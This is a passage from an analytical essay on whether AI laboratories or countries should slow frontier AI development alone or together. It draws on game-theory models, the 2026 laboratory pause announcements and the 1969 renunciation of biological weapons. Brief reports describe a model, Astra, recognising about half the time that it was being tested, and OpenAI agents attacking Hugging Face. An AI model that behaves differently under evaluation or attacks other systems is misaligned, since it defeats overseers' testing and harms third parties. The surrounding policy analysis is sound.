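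A shortage of chips limits leakage only if the laboratory that holds back keeps its chips. Suppose manufacturers can make a fixed number of chips and sell them all. If the laboratory leaves its chips idle or uses them for safety research, its rivals can't run more models. But if it buys fewer chips, its rivals buy the rest, and leakage in computing power is 100%. These effects are separate from any change in how fast rivals develop new models.

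The first few months after a laboratory or country holds back may understate how much activity will eventually move. A rival that is at full capacity this month may have a new data centre next year, and a customer tied to one supplier can leave when the contract ends. With carbon, the rise around French-owned sites in Africa took years to develop, and the pooled studies found clearer leakage in investment than in trade. For AI, chip orders and data centre plans outside the group holding back would probably give an earlier warning than customer numbers.

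## What can one actor achieve by holding back alone?

Suppose one leading AI laboratory stops training stronger models and its competitors don't. People who think this is a mistake give two conflicting reasons. Some say it would change nothing, because the competitors would carry on. Others say it would make things worse, because a careful laboratory would lose influence to less careful ones. Stopping alone might also achieve something, but much less than a rule shared by all the laboratories.

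Holding back alone makes a difference wherever harm is additive. In the thirteen-firm game, a firm that holds back alone still spares the group a loss of 0.6. In the case of the hospitals' training course, holding back changes nothing if fewer than seven others do the same. AI laboratories are harder to classify, but Gan has quantified their case.

### One laboratory out of three

In Gan's model, three racing laboratories each spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan makes one of them cut its share and works out how the other two would respond if each cared only about its own prospects:

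| Restrained laboratory's share | Each rival's share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

In the last row, the restrained laboratory practically stops. Its share of 0.06% is also the one that would suit the three laboratories best if they chose together. Acting alone, it lowers the risk by 18 points, and most of that reduction doesn't depend on how its rivals respond. Each laboratory produces a third of the danger in this model, so if the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. The other four points come from the rivals slowing down in response.

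When the laboratory is one of three and its rivals slow down too, it achieves only 27% of the common rule's gain. Measured by cumulative hazard, it achieves about two fifths of what the rule would. The first figure is lower because the probabilities of catastrophe from different sources don't simply add together. Removing one source of danger lowers the overall probability less when two large sources remain than when those are removed too.

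Under Gan's formulas, the rivals finish in about 20 months and the restrained laboratory in 69, so its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from a third to about 1%. Although its restraint makes a future in which anyone can make money more likely, its expected payoff still drops by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. A laboratory would therefore need some motive besides profit to hold back.

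Like Gan's other results, these numbers are only illustrative. The model keeps research shares fixed, so no laboratory can respond to what the others do. It also leaves out people changing employers, passing laws or changing their minds about the danger.

Gan's model also assumes identical laboratories, so it can't show whether a careful one should stop. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's safety matters. If a careful laboratory would cause a disaster 10% of the time if it won, a careless one 50% of the time, and each were equally likely to win, the overall risk would be 30%. If the careful laboratory dropped out, the risk would rise to 50%. So restraint can increase the risk if the danger depends mainly on which laboratory wins, but reduces it if every laboratory adds to the danger as it works.

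### Will rivals speed up or slow down?

In Gan's model, rivals sometimes speed up when one laboratory holds back. If a laboratory holds back slightly, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. Each rival then has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But as a rival's chance of winning rises towards one half, a month's head start adds more to that chance, so the rival also has a reason to speed up.

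Write Π for the prize, *B* for what a surviving laboratory has even without it, and *N* for the number of laboratories. If all start out equal, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down when

Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

and by speeding up when Π/*B* is smaller. Put differently, the prize has to make up more than (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1) of everything the industry stands to gain. With two laboratories this is always so. With three the prize must be more than half, with four more than two thirds, and with five more than three quarters. Lone restraint is therefore most likely to provoke rivals in a crowded industry where coming second is still quite profitable. Gan's own example sits exactly on the line, so a tiny cut would get no response at all, while the larger cuts in the table make rivals slow down.

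If the leader slows down, rivals that copy it may have to slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers what would happen if the United States acted without China. Chinese laboratories are about six to seven months behind, but would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. They train on the output of American models, reuse methods that American laboratories have proved, and sometimes benefit from leaks. If following saves them about six months and American laboratories hold back each new model for an extra six months, the Chinese lose roughly six months of models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change.

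Such a delay wouldn't slow American research itself. According to ChinaTalk, direct limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would substantially shrink the US lead, though probably not eliminate it. I think a complete stop would be riskier, because a follower can reach the level of the leader's last model by copying and then continue on its own, more slowly.

### Holding back before the talks

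Going first can also weaken a later negotiation, as the economist Michael Hoel showed for pollution in 1991. If countries never negotiate, one that cuts its emissions unilaterally lowers the total, although the others pollute somewhat more because each extra tonne now does less damage. If they negotiate afterwards, the total can, but need not, end up higher than if nobody had gone first. This can happen because the country that has already cut has less left to offer, and the others suffer less if the talks fail.

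A laboratory that has disbanded its training teams would be in a similar position, because it has little to trade for a rival's restraint, while one that could start again next month still has something to offer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The threat to resume would preserve the bargaining position that Hoel's country gives away, but it may not be very convincing from a government that has just called the work too dangerous.

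### The dispute over SURA

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. He coined the abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies, their employees and countries should stop building dangerous AI whatever others do. He wasn't arguing against a pause that everyone joins. He had made fun of people who answer proposals for a mutual pause with objections to a unilateral one in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026.

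Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, summarises Alexander's case before disputing it. Alexander thinks a global pause, Plan A, would be best but probably won't happen. Many good futures are therefore ones in which companies race and the careful ones make their AI safe in time, which he calls Plan C. That requires careful companies at the front, with worried people working in them. If those people quit and those companies stop, they give up much of the hope Plan C offers for a slightly better chance of Plan A, which Alexander suspects they may not even get.

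Zvi calls the point about futures without a global pause Alexander's strongest, and agrees that Plan C would suffer if everyone careful stopped. But he disagrees about what happens when one more person quits or one company slows down. He thinks the direct effect on Plan C could go either way, and that the public attention helps with both plans. He also rejects the argument that someone else will build the dangerous thing anyway, which he considers an excuse that would justify almost anything.

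The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a laboratory stops capability research on terms it sets itself, and moves the staff to safety work and products instead of firing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

This would considerably limit how much a laboratory loses by pausing. In Gan's model, a laboratory that arrives three months after two equal rivals still has a 29% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. But the disadvantage from pausing may be growing. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a month's pause currently lets rivals get about a month ahead. Once AI does all AI research, they could do several months' worth of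 research in that time.

Irving argues that a company's promise to pause if its rivals do isn't necessarily easier to obtain. The company would have to commit to acting on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. This is a good point, but his own plan runs into the same difficulty later, when the company has to decide whether anyone has followed.

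In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. As he describes it, the careful companies widen their lead, stop just before AI becomes really dangerous, make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. He argues that this is the same as ordinary racing until the final steps, with each group believing that it is the good one and must therefore get there first. Following an older idea of Alexander's own, he asks what would happen if everyone behaved this way, and answers that groups who are all sure of their good intentions would race each other.

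### What would change their minds?

Much of the disagreement comes down to three quantities. Write *g* for the chance of a global pause, *a* for the chance that things go well if there is one, and *c* for the chance that they go well if there isn't. Suppose that stopping alone raises *g* by Δ but lowers *c* by δ, because a careful laboratory has lost its lead. Stopping is worthwhile if

Δ × (*a* − *c* + δ) > (1 − *g*) × δ

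With *g* at 10% and *a* at 95%, both invented, stopping would have to raise the chance of a global pause by at least this much:

| Chance that things go well without a global pause | If stopping lowers it by 3 points | If stopping lowers it by half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 5.6 points | 1.0 point |
| 10% | 3.1 points | 0.5 points |

An optimist who thinks a careful laboratory's lead is worth a lot would want it to stop only if that more than doubled the odds of a global pause, while a pessimist who thinks the lead is worth little would accept an increase of half a percentage point. If every laboratory adds to the danger, as in Gan's model, stopping may help even if it persuades nobody else to stop.

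Alexander is nearer the top of the table. He told Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that he puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Habryka found it wild to expect a solution from a lead of six to twelve months. Zvi, who quotes the exchange, is unsure how likely Plan C is to fail but sees several ways the chance of doom could exceed 90%.

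The lead may also be much shorter than six months. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend on safety when it matters. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on one index of capability and trailed it by three points on another. Even a long lead could be lost to theft. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi (2026) recounts a warning from Christiano, a safety researcher, that if a laboratory built very powerful AI and then delayed using it, somebody might well steal the system or the techniques behind it. All this suggests a small δ, which favours stopping.

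The chance of a global pause looks low. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI by regulation. But American opinion moved quickly after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. It also cites an estimate by the pollster David Shor that AI had gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

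This is the best evidence that stopping can persuade others, but it concerns a person who quit, not a company that paused. The resignation also wasn't the only thing on voters' minds, since OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. Still, a warning from someone who gives up a well-paid job is hard to dismiss as marketing, while a company that pauses is easier to suspect of other motives.

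### What the laboratories did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it couldn't make its models adequately safe. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes this change. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition makes a pause unlikely when several laboratories are nearly level.

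OpenAI had already updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Rodriguez describes. Making one's behaviour depend on that of others can support cooperation, as repaying restraint with restraint did in Axelrod's tournaments. But this clause only allows OpenAI to become less careful when a rival does, and doesn't commit it to being more careful in response to a rival's caution.

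Both companies have nevertheless made some sacrifices to hold back. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to improve security and run more tests. According to Rodriguez, the testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was in a test, and OpenAI released it anyway. If the pause slowed the field, the effect was too brief to be obvious. By mid-November OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released new models.

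On 30 November Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pre-training its next flagship model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first and that no incident prompted the delay. The company had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than a hundred other employees. Amodei said the delay would last longer if security hadn't improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continued.

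Because they continued, the delay may matter much less than it sounds. Lifland reports a modelled estimate that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's less conspicuous promise in the same essay, not to use each new model for capability research for 14 days after training it, could achieve more. If Anthropic kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

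OpenAI responded within hours, but UA.News mentions no matching delay. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and wanted the whole industry to agree on safety rules so that cautious companies don't lose out to reckless ones. Three days is too short to judge whether anyone will follow. Some observers doubt Anthropic's motives. Critics have long accused it of using fear to obtain rules that suit it, and it had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier.

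Rivals have copied Anthropic on measures that require less sacrifice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting those practices. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and OpenAI soon promised the same. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls both commitments excellent but adds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised. Even CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, thinks it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

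Leading by example has done more to spread safety practices than to spread pauses. That isn't surprising, because adopting a safety practice may help a company recruit, while pausing slows it down. Amodei considers a full pause both infeasible and undesirable, and wants legislation to slow all the companies down.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

States have sometimes given up a weapon without waiting for their rivals. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and confine its research to defence. He extended the policy to toxins three months later, and the United States destroyed its stockpiles. In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

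The American example probably helped, but Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, before Nixon renounced them. The United States also gave up little. It had nuclear weapons, its generals saw little military use for biological ones, and it had good reason to discourage a weapon that much poorer countries could make. By contrast, an AI laboratory that stops training stronger models gives up the main thing it competes with.

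The convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. The Soviets couldn't check what the Americans were doing either. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before he emigrated, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed that the Americans were merely hiding their work better.

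The United States really stopped, but its rival didn't believe it and only pretended to stop, which went undetected for years. This is a problem for a pause that ends if nobody follows, because the side that pauses can be wrong about whether anyone has. In 1972 the United States had a signed treaty, and its rival appeared to have followed. A laboratory that paused on Irving's terms could make the same mistake if a rival announced a pause and kept training in secret.

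## When is restraint by a few large actors enough?

A laboratory that pauses on Irving's terms is betting that others will follow. If enough laboratories agreed beforehand to pause together, they could gain even if everyone else carried on. In an industry dominated by a few large companies, two or three might be enough.

### The smallest group that gains

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) considers dilemmas like that of the thirteen firms. He defines *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by holding back together even if nobody else does. Such a group is the minimum profitable coalition. Free riders outside it gain more than its members, but the members are still better off than if nobody had held back.

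Suppose *m* of the thirteen firms hold back. Each gives up its saving of 0.2, and together they spare the group 0.6*m*, of which every firm receives a thirteenth. A member gains if

0.6*m*/13 > 0.2

so *m* must be greater than 4.33, and the smallest group that gains has five firms. Compared with a world in which all thirteen delegate, they fare like this:

| Firms that hold back | Gain to each of them | Gain to each firm that delegates |
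|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.154 | +0.046 |
| 4 | −0.015 | +0.185 |
| 5 | +0.031 | +0.231 |
| 9 | +0.215 | +0.415 |
| 13 | +0.400 | (none delegate) |

More generally, the share of firms that hold back must exceed *s*/ℓ, the saving divided by the whole harm, which is one third here. With a hundred firms, 34 would have to hold back. This is true only if the firms split a fixed amount of harm. If each act of delegation instead harms every participant by 0.046 regardless of how many there are, five firms are enough in a group of any size.

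Schelling's examples differ in the same way. A certain number of shipowners can pay for a lighthouse however many others use its light. Saving the whales depends on how many whalers stay outside the agreement, because if enough of them hunt without restraint, any group that holds back can end up worse off.

Leakage has a similar effect on the thirteen firms. If 30% of the work moves to an outside firm that gives it to AI, each firm's restraint spares the thirteen only 0.42, and at least seven must hold back together to gain. At 50% leakage the minimum is nine, and at 60% it is eleven.

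Five firms still might not stay together, because each could do 0.154 better by leaving if the other four stayed.

### When one firm is large enough

Schelling assumes all participants are alike, but he notes that one who causes and suffers twice as much harm as the others can count as a coalition of two. The same reasoning extends the thirteen-firm example to firms of unequal size, a case that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model leaves out.

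Suppose each firm bears a share of the losses equal to its share of the market. A firm with market share σ then saves 0.2 and loses 0.6σ on each job it gives to AI. If σ is above one third, the firm does better by holding back, even if all its competitors delegate. If five of the original thirteen firms merged, they would have 38% of the market, so the merged firm would hold back without the agreement they needed as separate firms. With 30% leakage, a firm would need more than 48% of the market to do better by holding back alone.

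Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the shared benefit to make providing it alone worthwhile. The smaller members then free-ride on the large one.

Size also matters when no firm is that large. Suppose two firms have 20% of the market each and eleven small firms divide the rest equally. The two large firms gain by holding back together, because their combined share is 40%. At least seven of the small firms would have to hold back together to gain.

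Market share can be a poor guide to how much of the harm an actor bears, though. A laboratory with half the AI market wouldn't necessarily suffer half the damage from a catastrophe.

### Gaining without preventing the harm

When five of the thirteen firms hold back, the other eight still cause 62% of the original harm, which is a real improvement if the harm is lost sales. But suppose the firms are banks, and the payment system also fails if more than three of them stop checking what their AI systems do. The five banks that hold back would still gain from the sales they saved, but the payment system would fail because the other eight had stopped checking. At least ten banks would have to hold back to prevent that.

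A larger initial coalition isn't always better. Schelling points out that a coalition much larger than *k* can leave too few outsiders to form a profitable one of their own. If five of the thirteen firms commit to holding back, the remaining eight can gain 0.169 each if they all do the same, so all thirteen may end up restrained. If nine commit first, the remaining four would lose 0.015 each if they all joined in, so they have no reason to.

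Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, look for a different group, the smallest one whose precautions would lead everyone else to take precautions too. The hospitals that share a record system can have such a group, because once twelve have reliably committed to keeping a human in charge, the thirteenth gains by doing the same. The thirteen firms have no such group, because each firm gains by delegating no matter what the others do.

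### A joint pause by the leading laboratories

Few companies can train the most advanced AI models. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress and that the rest will struggle to catch up. Having so few leaders should make agreement easier. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down.

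In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The agreement would come after outside evaluators had started work inside each company, and before or alongside efforts to reach one with China. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, not halting training.

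How long the leading companies could hold back together depends on how far behind the others are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about four months. Chinese models lag by an average of seven months, and ChinaTalk adds about two more because American laboratories often keep their best models to themselves before release. A newer example fits these estimates. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) noted that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, reached a score on Epoch's index that an American model had first exceeded exactly six months earlier.

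Suppose the followers are seven months behind and keep going at their present speed. If the leaders stop completely, the followers catch up in seven months. If the leaders continue at half speed, the followers take fourteen months to catch up, and the leaders make seven months' worth of progress in that time. Either way, the leaders can delay their own progress by seven months before they lose their lead.

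Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. But he also says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). With a twelve-month lead, the American companies could just about manage a one-year delay by using up the whole lead. For a two-year delay, they would need the followers to slow down too, or a larger lead.

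The followers would probably slow down somewhat, because they would have less to copy. The leaders' advantage in computing power may also matter more than their lead in months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in computing power over China at about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, and he estimates that this lets it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed keeps growing with the square root of computing power, the American laboratory could halve its research computing and still be about 30% faster.

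On these figures, a partial slowdown is much more feasible than a complete stop. Parrack considers several ways his argument could fail, including that China might pool its computing power when the United States can't, or that American controls on chip exports might stop working. But he sees the danger of theft as another reason to slow down, since laboratories would have time to improve their security.

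The number of laboratories that join also matters. Abu Baker argues that a slowdown of about a month would need only Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps Google. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic concluded a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries. Both may be right, because a coalition that can safely hold back for a month may be too small to do so for a year. American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a short pause must include all the leaders. Google, for instance, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026.

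In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Microsoft all said they supported slowing down. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint.

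An agreement might also be illegal. Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of an unlawful deal to slow development, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Amodei had already acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asked for a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. Such a law would remove the need for a voluntary coalition of American companies, but it wouldn't bind their Chinese competitors.

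### Chip suppliers and governments

Every laboratory needs chips, and very few companies can supply the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines that TSMC uses. If one of these companies refused a customer, the customer would have few alternatives. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce only 4% as much total computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment*. In the leakage formula, this means outsiders can hardly increase their supply.

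But these companies have little reason to hold back on their own, because a chipmaker loses all the profit on each chip it doesn't sell, while others get most of any gain in safety. So in practice, governments make the decision. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up.

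Amodei wants the United States and its allies to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, prevent smuggling, and stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he believes this could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. A wider lead would allow a longer pause, but American companies could just as well use it to keep racing each other.

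Export controls may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Noahpinion argues instead that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if American AI is comfortably ahead. So far there is little evidence for either view.

If the United States and China each controlled their own companies, there would be only two players, but that might not solve the problem. Schelling shows that when two equal blocs face each other, each may prefer to hold back whatever the other does, to do the same as the other, or to do the opposite, or both may remain in a prisoner's dilemma. If the thirteen firms formed blocs of six and seven, each bloc would hold back without any agreement, because each would be larger than the smallest group that gains from holding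 back. But two military rivals, unlike the firms in the example, also care about who is ahead, so each may prefer to race even though it would bear about half the harm.

The case for an agreement is that it would remove the limit set by the Chinese laboratories' lag. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze in which both countries stop training and releasing new models until they can ensure that AI won't escape human control. Amodei says any agreement must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating wouldn't threaten the other side's military survival. He suggests less ambitious options, such as banning certain dangerous uses, testing models for severe risks or setting up a global standards body. A broad limit on the speed of development would be much harder, because the reward for cheating could be enormous.

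Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the co-founders of Gladstone AI, consider even a treaty unrealistic. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris points out that the US Senate would have to ratify one, and that nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped. The brothers expect Trump and Xi to agree to a pause directly with each other after an AI disaster that kills many people. If they're right, verification technology has to be ready before the disaster, because there may be little time to develop it afterwards.

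### Stopping new models does not stop people using old ones

Block and millions of other users could keep using their AI tools even if every frontier laboratory stopped training new models. Withdrawing existing American models might not stop them either. Kumari cites an estimate that recent Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks tracked by one measurement company, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. Chinese open-source models also made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the previous year.

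Slowing development might even encourage delegation. Parrack defines pacing as running research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. A laboratory that uses less computing power for research has more to sell to customers and may cut its prices. If lower prices raised each firm's saving in the thirteen-firm example from 0.2 to 0.3, the smallest profitable coalition would grow from five firms to seven.

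Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* advises governments to target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, ideally speeding it up. This makes sense if the danger comes from future models. It would help a hospital whose doctors are already losing their skills only by stopping AI from getting better, which in Huang and Vishnoi's model keeps the boundary for losing skills from moving further.

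Coalitions among users would also need far more members. If 30,000 equal firms split the harm as the thirteen do, 10,001 of them would have to hold back before any of them gained. Restraint by two or three companies could be enough only if a few very large employers did much of the delegating.

### Would a freeze protect the leaders?

Smaller AI companies object that a slowdown would make the leaders' temporary advantage permanent. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a private agreement would favour the few laboratories that already have the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro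 Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies locked out of a market have to sell themselves to the leader or close.

These companies have an obvious interest in the matter. The AI company Perplexity said that people should be sceptical when a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. They should be equally sceptical when a competitor opposes regulation that would hold it back. But the objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it may be correct even if the leaders are sincere.

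Whether it is correct depends largely on which companies have to stop. Bellamy's institute can use the time to catch up if only the leaders have to stop, but it stays six months behind if everyone does. The waiting period that Anthropic has adopted applies only to models that advance the frontier, and a law could do the same. A smaller company could then develop freely until it reached the frontier, when the leaders' rule would apply to it too. But this freedom limits how long the leaders can reasonably hold back, especially if some of the companies catching up are less careful.

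A pause that lets smaller companies catch up on models may not be enough to keep the market open. The leaders could use the time to move staff and computing power to products, lower their prices and tie customers to their services. Competition authorities would have to watch for this. Having fewer competitors could make the race safer, since two laboratories go more slowly than three in Gan's model, but a government that accepted this argument would be accepting more concentrated economic power to reduce the danger.

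Freedom Bunker reports a further objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He thinks that even rules aimed only at frontier laboratories would let the leaders write them and keep others out, because the leaders can afford many lawyers. He also complains that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI but doesn't explain how to control the officials who could switch it off. Zvi, who supports regulation, has a related worry about the risk reports that Amodei wants companies to produce. He doubts that anyone can write requirements that a determined company couldn't get round, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

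Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. If the leading laboratories controlled this body, it would closely resemble the private agreement that Frosst opposes. A public agency would avoid that problem, but it would need experts who understand frontier models, and most of those experts work for the companies it would regulate.

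## Why do voluntary coalitions stay small, and can penalties on outsiders enlarge them?

If five of the thirteen firms hold back together, any one of them could gain 0.154 by leaving, provided the other four kept holding back. But four firms are too few to gain by holding back, so they would start delegating too. The firm that left would then gain nothing, so it does better to stay and gain 0.031.

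The five firms are a self-enforcing coalition, meaning that no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues introduced these conditions in 1983 to study price cartels. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993) and Scott Barrett (1994) applied them to environmental treaties and found that self-enforcing coalitions are usually small.

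### Why a sixth firm leaves

Here is what one member of the coalition gains by staying or leaving, compared with a world in which all thirteen firms delegate:

| Size of the coalition | Member's gain if it stays | Member's gain if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.031 | 0 (the other four give up) |
| 6 | +0.077 | +0.231 |
| 10 | +0.262 | +0.415 |
| 13 | +0.400 | +0.554 |

A member of a group of six can leave safely because the other five still gain by holding back. For the same reason, no outsider joins a group of five. The outsider already gains 0.231 and would gain only 0.077 as the sixth member. So five firms hold back and secure 38% of what all thirteen could gain together (2 out of 5.2). Even this group may never form, because a firm that holds back alone loses 0.154.

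Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement among firms enforces itself, which seems to contradict the coalition models. In their model, a firm always gains by defecting while all the others keep to the agreement. The coalition models instead let the remaining members decide again after a firm leaves. Which approach fits better depends on whether those members notice the departure and can still change course.

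A firm that secretly leaves the group of five gains 0.185 per period until the others notice, six times what it gained as a member. If they notice after one period and abandon the agreement permanently, the firm stays only if its discount factor is at least 0.83. An agreement among all thirteen needed a discount factor of only 0.28, because each firm had much more to lose.

Coalitions can be even smaller when each further task is harder to automate than the last. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that *M* firms deciding together would each automate a share

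(*s* − *M*ℓ/*N*)/*k*

of their tasks. With their illustrative parameters and thirteen firms, three firms acting together would automate 62% each instead of 67%. All thirteen acting together would automate 35%. Applying the two stability conditions to this formula, the largest coalition that holds has three members, however many firms there are. Three out of thirteen would remove less than 4% of the excess automation.

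Barrett found the same limit of three members for treaties with this mathematical structure. If a fourth member leaves, the other three restrain themselves only a little less, which is too mild a punishment to stop it from leaving.

### Barrett's paradox

The stable coalition in the thirteen-firm game grows when delegating saves more, because more firms must then hold back together before any of them gains. But a larger saving also means that restraint is worth less to the group. With the harm fixed at 0.6 per delegating firm, the figures are:

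| Saving from delegating | Stable coalition | Its total gain | Total gain if all thirteen held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 firms | 1.1 | 7.15 |
| 0.20 | 5 firms | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.40 | 9 firms | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.55 | 12 firms | 0.6 | 0.65 |

Twelve of the thirteen firms join when there is almost nothing to gain, but only two join when there is most to gain. Barrett found the same pattern for treaties, with large coalitions forming mainly where full cooperation would have improved little on what countries did anyway. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that an agreement has changed much. If every AI laboratory signed a safety pledge, the first thing to check would be whether any of them had to give something up.

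### Holding a larger coalition together

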